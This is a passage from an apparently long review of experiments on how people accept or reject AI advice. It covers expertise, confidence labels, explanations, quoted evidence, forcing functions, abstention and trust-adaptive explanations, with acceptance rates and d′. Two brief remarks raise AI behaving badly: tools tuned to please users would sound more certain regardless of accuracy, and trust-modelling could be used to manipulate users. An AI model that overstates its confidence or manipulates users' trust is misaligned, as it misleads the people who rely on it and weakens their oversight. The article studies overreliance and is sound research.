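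Some details suggest that people relied on what they were shown. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a dataset about lying and 16% of the time on one about values, although they couldn't see which candidate ranked first. On one factual dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people who were meant to fill in the rest mostly reviewed finished answers. On detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, but it rose on safe plans. People with assistance approved more plans of both kinds, which is a change in response bias.

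*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers from May 2026, provides weaker evidence of the same pattern. On the low-confidence questions described earlier, seeing GPT-5-mini's top two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone (37.7%). Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Accuracy did not fall as it did in the October study, likely in part because the questions were so hard that people working alone got few of them right. Splitting questions into subtasks helped with long texts and factual searches but not with detecting deception, where the subtasks tended to address the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being honest.

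### What expertise changes

On the whole, the evidence suggests that experts certify AI outputs better than novices do. It is less clear whether experts are better at telling good advice from bad or just more sceptical of all advice.

An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closest to separating the two. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI that was always right on the first ten and wrong on 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

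| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists seem to have been better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones, not just more sceptical, because they did not reject more of the correct suggestions. Still, more than half of their ratings were wrong when the AI was wrong.

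In the coding-agent study, self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The study also gives no acceptance rate for correct code, so the differences could reflect skill or general suspicion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than specialists do, but this too could reflect either less skill or less suspicion of AI in general.

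Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, Python expertise or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. Half of the assertions in their study were correct, so participants who were better at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones should have been more accurate. This fits Berger and colleagues' earlier finding that strong and weak performers responded similarly to advice.

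These results conflict less than they seem to, because Berger and colleagues measured how people respond when the AI contradicts them, while a certification test also includes cases where they agree. Suppose a novice working alone answers 60% of yes/no questions correctly and an expert 90%, and their errors are independent of the AI's. Both certify any AI answer that matches their own. When the AI contradicts them, both accept 60% of its correct answers and 35% of its incorrect ones.

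| | Correct outputs certified | Incorrect outputs certified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 84% | 61% | 0.72 |
| Expert | 96% | 42% | 1.97 |

The expert is much better at certifying outputs, entirely because they know more of the answers; they are no better at weighing advice. This is probably the main way expertise helps, and it would explain why experts gain little advantage when an error is outside what they know or looks right to everyone. A job title is therefore a poor guide to who should review an AI's work. An employer can learn more by having candidates answer sample cases without the AI, particularly cases the AI gets wrong.

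## Showing users confidence, explanations or evidence

An organisation that can't choose its reviewers can still give them more information. Most tools add a statement of how confident the AI is, an explanation of how it reached the answer, or the evidence behind it. Any of these might help users accept more correct outputs and fewer incorrect ones, which would raise d′. But it might just make users more or less willing to accept all outputs, whether correct or incorrect. Final accuracy can rise in either case, so we can't use it to tell which has happened.

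### Calibrated scores and single cases

A calibrated confidence score matches how often the AI is right across a group of outputs. One in five of the outputs marked 80% will be wrong, and users can't tell from the score which ones.

To be useful, confidence scores must vary between outputs as well as be calibrated. A tool that is right 85% of the time could give every output a score of 85% and be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would give users no reason to accept one output rather than another. If a tool instead marks half of its 1,000 outputs 95% and the other half 75%, and both figures are accurate, a user who accepts only the outputs marked 95% accepts 475 of the 850 correct outputs (56%) and 25 of the 150 incorrect ones (17%), without reading any of them. By the cost rule, this policy is right if accepting an error is between three and 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct output.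 Below that range the user should accept every output, and above it none, so the scores would make no difference.

Users may also have information the AI lacks. If they know that a source document is out of date, for example, they should give less weight to even a well-calibrated score. Scores that are calibrated overall may also be too high for one kind of case, such as handwritten forms.

### How confidence labels move both rates

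Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered first, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. People working alone in a pilot study were right on about 26%.

On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in a right suggestion or low confidence in a wrong one, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw it. On seven puzzles, the label showed high confidence in a wrong suggestion or low confidence in a right one, and accuracy rose by only two points. The other five puzzles had a medium-confidence label.

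Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but they were better than that. A calibrated AI would be wrong on some of its high-confidence answers, whereas these labels gave the answer away. Participants also saw both kinds of label in one session, so a high or low label pointed the right way on only eight puzzles out of 15. They had little reason to follow it, but they did. The paper reports odds ratios, which imply roughly these rates:

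| AI's stated confidence | Wrong first answers corrected after a correct suggestion | Right first answers given up after an incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| High | 63% | 32% |
| Medium | 42% | 7% |
| Low | 17% | 13% |

People accepted both correct and incorrect suggestions more often with a high label than with a low one. Whether labels widen the gap between the two acceptance rates across all of a tool's outputs therefore depends on which suggestions get high labels. If every correct suggestion had a high label and every incorrect one a low label, people would accept about 63% of correct suggestions and 13% of incorrect ones. If the labels were reversed, they would accept 17% of correct suggestions and 32% of incorrect ones.

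Everyone saw the same labels on the same puzzles in the same order, so these figures compare different puzzles. That may be why the medium label has the lowest rate in the last column. On a four-point scale, participants rated high-confidence suggestions 2.48 for usefulness and low-confidence ones 1.87, but they rated matching labels only slightly higher than mismatched ones (2.21 and 2.09). A company that adjusted its tool to please users would probably make it sound more certain, whether or not it was right.

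Older research has similar findings. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which people trusted an AI more when it stated over 80% confidence and were sceptical when it stated under 60%. They also cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found in 2022 that overstating an AI's confidence can improve users' accuracy. This can happen when users would otherwise accept too little advice from a good AI. *Show me the evidence* cites a 2024 study which found that verbal hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." can reduce overreliance. Hedges should also widen the gap between how often users certify correct and incorrect outputs if the AI hedges mainly when it is wrong.

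### Learning to read the scores

People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they quickly find out whether the AI was right. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people online. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour a simulated AI judged most numerous and how confident it was. They decided whether the AI was right and were then told whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and someone who read its scores perfectly could have judged 97% of its answers correctly.

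| AI's confidence | Right answers accepted, first and last ten rounds | Wrong answers accepted, first and last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 72% and 90% | 48% and 18% |
| Too high | About 72% and 92% | 62% and 19% |
| Reversed (more often right when less confident) | 51% and 73% | 68% and 35% |

Participants adapted about as well to an underconfident AI as to an overconfident one. Reversed confidence scores were much harder to adapt to, and 44% of the participants who saw them were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds.

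Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the user's own estimate of the chance that it is right, then

log[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)].

Here *b* is the user's baseline trust and *w* is how strongly the user responds to differences between scores. Someone who took the scores at face value would have *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. The average starting values were about 0.60 and 0.69, so a new user treats a stated 10% as 29%, 50% as 65% and 90% as 89%. After each round, the user adjusts both values in proportion to the surprise, *g* − *v*, where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

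new *b* = *b* + α_b(*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + α_w(*g* − *v*) × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)].

Suppose an overconfident AI states 90% and is wrong. At that group's average learning rates after an error (0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*), *b* falls to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59, so the user will treat the next 90% as about 82%. When the scores were reversed, people who failed to learn adjusted *b* about as fast as the others but hardly changed *w*, so they never came to accept that higher confidence could be a bad sign.

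Users probably wouldn't learn this well at work. Half of the AI's answers in the experiment were wrong, and participants found out immediately. A tool with a 5% error rate makes two or three mistakes in 50 outputs, and its users may not hear about them for months. Correcting the scores before showing them is safer than relying on users to correct for them.

### Why explanations might expose errors

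Explanations could help by giving users more places to find a mistake. Suppose an AI recommends a drug dose and explains that the patient weighs 80 kg. A nurse who knows that the patient is a toddler can reject the dose without knowing how to calculate it. If wrong answers tend to come with worse reasons than right answers do, explanations should raise the correct-acceptance rate and lower the false-acceptance rate.

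This assumes that users can recognise a bad reason, and that wrong answers come with bad reasons. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, which can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Even before they became common, the evidence for explanations was weak. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites Bansal and colleagues' 2021 experiment, in which explanations raised acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice, and a meta-analysis in which explanations added no benefit beyond that of seeing the AI's prediction. It also cites a finding that explanations with no real content can increase trust.

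*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is a good test of the theory and uses a newer model. Its 240 participants had all bought or assessed used cars before, but none did so professionally. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had independently determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, and some saw written explanations.

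| Shown with the overall verdict | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 0.24 |
| An explanation | 72% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Separate verdicts, all with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 |

With both additions, people accepted 77.4% of correct advice instead of 67.8%, but they also accepted 64.6% of incorrect advice instead of 56.2%, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed. Final accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because the AI was usually right, though participants would have reached 75% by accepting all of its advice.

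Explanations alone did somewhat better than the separate verdicts. They significantly raised acceptance of correct advice without measurably raising acceptance of incorrect advice. But the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice, because the two effects did not differ significantly.

When the AI's verdicts from a car's photographs and specifications agreed, showing them separately raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of incorrect advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed both rates by no more than one percentage point. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate in both situations, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. Participants seem to have treated two answers from one model as independent confirmation, much like the teams mentioned earlier who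 were reassured when an AI system agreed with their wrong answer.

In many real systems, disagreement between parts of a model predicts errors, and users who got feedback might learn to treat it as a warning. Users in this experiment could not learn this, because disagreement did not predict errors and they got no feedback.

### Explanations that help on one task and not on another

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports different results for two kinds of reasoning problem. The participants were university students in science and technology, paid for each right answer.

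In the first of three experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles that required them to find the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% to 48.8%, so the explanation did not improve it. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

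The second experiment used similar puzzles with 100 students in five groups, and the AI was right on six of the ten puzzles each student saw. Students who saw an explanation written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the AI's answer 84.2% of the time when it was right, but found the right answer only 16.2% of the time when it was wrong. For students who saw the probability that an AI gave to each option, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. The students who saw probabilities seemed to judge the answers better, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the two groups saw answers from different models.

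The students didn't use all the information in the probabilities. Those who saw them were right 60.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% under a simple rule: use the AI's answer when its top two probabilities are far enough apart, and otherwise keep the student's. They worked this out afterwards from the same data, so the rule might do less well on new puzzles.

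The third experiment gave 80 students ten law-school admission questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, again 60% accurate on the chosen questions.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
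| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The third column isn't exactly 100% minus the false-acceptance rate, because some students may have rejected the AI's wrong answer and then chosen another wrong one. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted at most 52.5% of its errors. They improved on both kinds of question and were more accurate than the AI alone. The theory predicts this, but almost no other study has found it.

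Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped because the questions were also in words. A student can compare each step of a written argument with the short passage on the screen, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes to use it. The probabilities helped less here because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each group had 20 students, and all the evidence about errors comes from four questions. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, which is probably a copying mistake. The gain in accuracy is better supported, because further tests compared the groups in pairs.

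### Three changes to a language model's advice

An older experiment with a similar task found much less separation. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people online to answer two law-school admission questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o with its reasoning, and answered again. About half of the advice was wrong. One group saw the advice unchanged, and each of the other three saw a modified version:

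- A disclaimer reminded people to verify the information.
- Coloured highlighting marked the words that GPT-4o had been least sure of when it generated them.
- The researchers removed the final answer but left the reasoning, so that people had to work the answer out.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as accepted if the person moved more than halfway towards the AI's estimate, and as correct if it would have improved the person's own estimate.

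| Change to the advice | Law questions: correct and incorrect advice accepted | Jars: correct and incorrect advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% and 56% | 80% and 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% and 44% | 74% and 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% and 38% | 80% and 58% |
| Final answer removed | 58% and 37% | 45% and 45% |

On the law questions, highlighting lowered acceptance of correct and incorrect advice by similar amounts, plausibly because a model's uncertainty about the next word need not reflect uncertainty about the facts. Removing the final answer reduced acceptance of incorrect advice more than correct advice, but in the jar task it eliminated the difference between the two. Many people there apparently preferred to keep their own estimate rather than finish the calculation.

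The plain disclaimer was the only change that improved both rates, and only on the law questions. Bo and colleagues found that the improvement in the ratio between the rates was just significant (*p* = 0.04). The test used two questions and about 170 usable decisions per group, so the disclaimer should be tested again before a company puts it on every answer. People may also stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes. After answering the law questions, participants had gained more confidence when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than when they chose correctly, so their confidence did not show whether they had used the advice well.

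### Evidence without a verdict

The clearest example of a display that widened the gap comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People recruited online checked whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. An AI assistant based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, checked the same sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, extracted verbatim quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

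The assistant was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and individuals working alone were right 75.1% of the time. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, where it was right only 60.5% of the time. Ten groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output.

People could rate a sentence only as accurate or inaccurate for the purposes of scoring, so when the assistant was wrong, anyone who was also wrong had agreed with it. The published accuracies therefore give these rates of agreement (the researchers' totals imply the figure of 55%):

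| Shown to the person | Agreed with the assistant when it was right | Agreed with the assistant when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 39% | 33 points |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 36% | 43 points |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 55% | About 31 points |

The quotations helped people when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With the assistant's reasoning and verdict added, people certified both correct and incorrect outputs far more often than people working alone did, and the gap between the two rates was about the same as without help. Also showing the assistant's confidence did not prevent this, even though it was low for all of these sentences. Neither search results without the selected quotations nor a pair of arguments for opposite verdicts made a difference.

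People in the first two rows never saw the verdict, so their figures measure how often they agreed with it, not how often they accepted it. The difference hardly matters to someone designing a review step, who mainly needs to know how many of the AI's errors reviewers miss.

But the benefit was modest and did not last. The quotations raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3% (*p* = 0.023), the only significant improvement among nine kinds of assistance. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, practice had raised their unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. The full output with verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate. A bonus worth an hour's pay for high accuracy didn't stop people from following wrong verdicts.

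The finding also applies only where the assistant was unsure. On sentences where it was more confident, some displays that included its conclusions did better than quotations alone. The assistant was nearly always right on those sentences, so it helped to push people generally towards agreeing with it. Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3% accuracy, by using the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and a majority vote of people shown quotations when it was not. They chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the result a little.

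An earlier fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), similarly found that retrieved passages did not cause overreliance, but that people shown explanations tended to believe incorrect ones. Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

Newer studies mostly agree. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. All 15 of its answers were accurate, so the researchers had the model write plausible wrong ones, and about 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. One group was given the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third an explanation by the same model.

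People with the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged the answers about as accurately. People with explanations were also fast, but they accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. A product that uses a similar instruction is likely to lead users to miss more errors too. Explanations may have done more harm when the answers were complex, and the full article may be safer for those.

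Explanations may do less harm when users can also easily see the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They could click to open two source documents. Whether or not the AI was right, they most often named the documents as the most useful information. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

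Participants who saw an explanation used the documents less, but they consulted the documents when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that explanations did not increase overreliance in this experiment. It may have mattered that the documents were already in the window. In another study, cited in *Show me the evidence*, the sources were links to outside pages, and people clicked at least one only 22–28% of the time.

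### When checking is easier than answering

These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations improve decisions mainly when they let people verify an answer. People can compare a quotation with a sentence in seconds, and they can check an argument about a short passage against that passage. By contrast, a used-car buyer who reads that a price is fair for the mileage learns what the AI considered but gets no new way to check whether the price is fair. For the visual puzzles, checking an explanation takes almost as much work as solving the puzzle.

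Suppose an AI summary of a contract gives a termination date that is 95% likely to be right. A wrong date would take a lawyer 60 minutes to put right later, and rejecting the date means spending ten minutes finding it by hand. Accepting it unchecked loses an expected 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes. If checking means searching the whole contract for ten minutes, the lawyer should accept the date unchecked and will miss every error. If the tool shows the clause beside the date and checking takes 20 seconds, the lawyer should check every time. An explanation that argues for the date without quoting the clause still leaves the lawyer with a ten-minute check, so it can change only how willing the lawyer is to accept the date.

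This may also be why practised fact-checkers stopped benefiting from the quotations. People who can quickly find good sources themselves save little time when an AI does it for them.

Evidence can mislead users too, because the AI selects it. The dermatologists described earlier were much more likely to accept a wrong answer when they thought a citation supported it. Excerpts are also much more useful for catching false statements than for noticing omissions. Irons and colleagues cite research in which people who worked from retrieved passages were faster than people who searched the full text, but missed more of the key information. The lawyer in the example can confirm in 20 seconds that the contract contains the quoted termination clause, but would have to read the whole file to find out that a later amendment had replaced it.

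## Changing the order and procedure of the decision

Evidence on the screen helps only the users who look at it. An organisation can also change the procedure, for example by hiding the AI's answer until users have given their own, having the AI give no answer on some cases, or asking a second person to settle disagreements. Most of these changes require extra time or staff, so they are worthwhile only if they prevent enough mistakes.

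### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick decision so that people have to think before they go on. Medicine and aviation used them long before AI, as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". The best-known test with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

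The researchers tried three forcing devices. Some participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Some saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Others saw a message that the AI was processing the image and had to wait 30 seconds. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately or had no AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with a forcing device followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The correct-acceptance rates in the table are derived from the published accuracies, which were almost the same overall (57% and 56%).

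| | Correct picks accepted | Incorrect picks accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 72% | 64% | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| Forcing device | 67% | 48% | 0.49 | −0.19 |

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, object that forcing functions also reduce reliance on correct predictions. The table supports this, but reliance on correct predictions fell much less than reliance on incorrect ones, so people probably got somewhat better at telling the two apart. They still did worse than people with no AI on the questions the AI got wrong, picking the right ingredient 27% of the time compared with 49%.

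Forcing devices look less useful when errors are rare. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and a reviewer sees 100 of its outputs. If the rates in the table still held, a forcing device would prevent the reviewer from accepting about 0.8 errors but lead them to reject about five more correct outputs. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if accepting an error is at least six times as bad as rejecting a correct output. A 30-second wait per output would also add 50 minutes of work. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three devices, so it makes sense to start with the button.

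Later results are mixed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, physicians who had to make their own assessment took longer on each diagnosis but were no better at overseeing the AI. The researchers suggest that the extra work may still help physicians keep their diagnostic skills.

A more specific prompt did better. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and others answered both sets or neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did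 not increase mental effort. Combining the two sets appeared to be no better and perhaps worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so choosing between the two sets by user preference would have favored the less effective one.

Anyone copying this idea should also count the good drafts that users reject. The questions might work better than a wait because a wait gives people time but no guidance on how to use it. In the coding-agent study described earlier, nearly everyone did some extra checking, and most failures came from checking the wrong thing.

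### Letting the AI abstain

An AI can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose a tool would be right on 850 of 1,000 cases, and it abstains on the 200 where it is least confident. If it would have been right on 120 of those, users see 730 correct outputs and 70 incorrect ones. Abstaining removes 80 of the 150 errors before users have to catch them, even if users accept correct and incorrect outputs at the same rates as before. But people then have to handle 200 cases alone, including the 120 where the AI would have been right.

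The calculation changes if abstention affects how users treat the remaining advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants answered first and then saw advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One group received advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four. On the last two decisions, both groups received good advice that differed from their first answers.

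| Last two decisions | Advice accepted if the AI always advised | Advice accepted if the AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highest (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to accept advice. Willingness fell slightly among everyone else, but that could be due to chance. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, and the accuracy of their first answers did not predict how they responded to abstention.

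Abstaining mainly prevented a decline in acceptance. When their first answer was wrong, self-rated experts who always received advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later, while acceptance in the abstaining group rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion, and experts in the abstaining group did report less effort (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised acceptance by only about two percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference remains unexplained.

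All the advice in this experiment was good, so the experiment provides a correct-acceptance rate but no false-acceptance rate. Experts who receive less advice might also accept a larger share of the errors that remain in it. The AI abstained at random, although participants were told that it would advise when its input was likely to help. A real tool would abstain on its weakest cases, which would give users a good reason to accept more of the advice it did give.

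Abstention takes no extra staff time except on the cases the AI leaves unanswered. But in the respiratory-failure experiment described earlier, clinicians whose AI withheld doubtful predictions failed more often to treat patients who needed treatment. The message shown when the AI abstains should therefore state that it could not judge the case, so that nobody takes a missing prediction as reassurance.

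### Responding to the user's trust

The same user may accept too much advice on one case and too little on another. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tracked this variation over 30 questions. For each question, users gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One group was 20 doctors recruited online, who chose between four possible diagnoses for invented patients. The doctors alone were right 74% of the time, and the simulated AI was right 71% of the time.

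When the AI contradicted them, the doctors accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They accepted about 32% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and about 60% otherwise. Pairing the two lower-trust rates and the two higher-trust rates gives a d′ of about 0.9 for each pair, while c falls from 0.94 to 0.20 as trust rises. This pairing is rough, because "lower" and "otherwise" each cover a wide range of trust. Still, trust seems to have changed how readily the doctors accepted advice, with little effect on how well they judged it.

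The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. Trust questionnaires in other studies predicted behaviour much less well. One reason is that Srinivasan and Thomason averaged many decisions at each level of trust, which hides differences between individuals. They also asked about trust immediately before the next case, instead of once at the end.

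The AI then responded to the latest trust rating. If trust was 4 or lower, it added an explanation supporting its answer. If trust was 9 or 10, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Across the doctors' task and two versions of a science quiz for lay people, the supporting explanations reduced rejections of correct answers at low trust by 13% to 31%, and the counter-explanations reduced acceptances of incorrect answers at high trust by 10% to 23%. Showing the same explanations on every question worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

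Srinivasan and Thomason also tried slowing people down on the science quiz. When trust was high, a compulsory ten-second pause after the advice appeared reduced reliance errors. When trust was low, a ten-second message falsely saying that the AI was thinking did not help.

A final experiment tested the adaptive explanations on the science quiz with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B from 2024. Thirty people had the adaptive version and thirty did not. The figures cover only questions where the model contradicted the user.

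| | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted at low trust | 35% | 56% |
| Incorrect advice accepted at high trust | 56% | 42% |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates, low and high trust combined | 17 points | 32 points |
| Final accuracy, low and high trust combined | 58% | 68% |

The gap between how often users accepted correct and incorrect outputs can be calculated from the published sum of the two error rates. It nearly doubled, which would be unlikely if users had only become more inclined to accept or reject outputs in general. Part of the improvement may come from users alternating less between accepting too many outputs and too few.

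Few workplaces could use this method as it stands. Users had to rate their trust after every case, and they learned the right answer immediately. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of recent answers, their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust users reported, and none of their methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. A tool might instead ask for a rating every 20 cases, though nobody has shown this would be often enough.

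High trust is sometimes justified. If the AI is much more accurate than the user, having it argue against its own answers may do more harm than good. Srinivasan and Thomason also recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust, since the same technique could be used to manipulate them.

### Training people who misjudge themselves

People who overrate their own ability have reason to ignore good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this in 249 people recruited online. They answered logic questions about short passages, first alone and then again after seeing advice that was right two-thirds of the time. After the first six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

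Half of the participants then took a four-question tutorial in which the AI was right twice and wrong twice. After giving each final answer, they saw the correct one. If they had chosen wrongly, they also read why the correct answer was right and theirs was wrong. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered six more questions.

On the first six questions, people who overestimated their score accepted 27% of the correct advice that contradicted their wrong answers, compared with 58% for people who estimated their score accurately. The comparison is partly circular because people estimated their score on answers they gave after seeing the advice, so rejecting good advice lowered their score and made them more likely to count as overestimating it.

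The table covers the people who took the tutorial. The acceptance rates include only disagreements in which either the person or the AI was right.

| | Correct advice accepted, before and after | Incorrect advice accepted, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimated their score (50 people) | 24% and 36% | 71% and 48% | 46% and 51% |
| Underestimated their score (37 people) | 68% and 45% | 28% and 70% | 73% and 55% |

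The tutorial seems to have helped people who overestimated themselves and harmed people who underestimated themselves. He and colleagues used a stricter significance level because they were testing several hypotheses. The declines in the second row meet that level, but the improvements in the first row do not. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have given underestimators the false impression that they were better than the AI. That would explain why they accepted correct advice less often, but not why they accepted incorrect advice much more often.

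Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. People who underestimated their score had, on average, just scored well, and some of them had been lucky. Anyone who does unusually well on six questions will probably do worse on the next six, with or without a tutorial, and anyone who does unusually badly will probably do better. He and colleagues found no significant difference on the last six questions between people who had taken the tutorial and people who had not. They think the tutorial's benefits and harms cancelled out, but it may also have done very little. Comparing underestimators who took the tutorial with those who did not would help to settle this. The false-acceptance rates are also very noisy, because each person saw only two wrong suggestions in each set of six.

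The tutorial took at least four minutes per person, and the researchers had to write an explanation for every possible answer by hand. Teaching people where the AI fails might be more useful. He et al. cite an experiment by Chiang et al. in which a short session on how a model's accuracy varied between kinds of data reduced overreliance on the model in unfamiliar cases. Such training gives users a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, whereas teaching them to be modest about their own ability mostly changes how often they defer.

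### Deciding separately and breaking ties

The remedies so far all leave one person to weigh the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids this, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person decides the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI decides the same case separately.
3. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person decides.

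The procedure was tested on the ten datasets described earlier by pairing the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving one person advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The estimated overall gain was 4.45 points.

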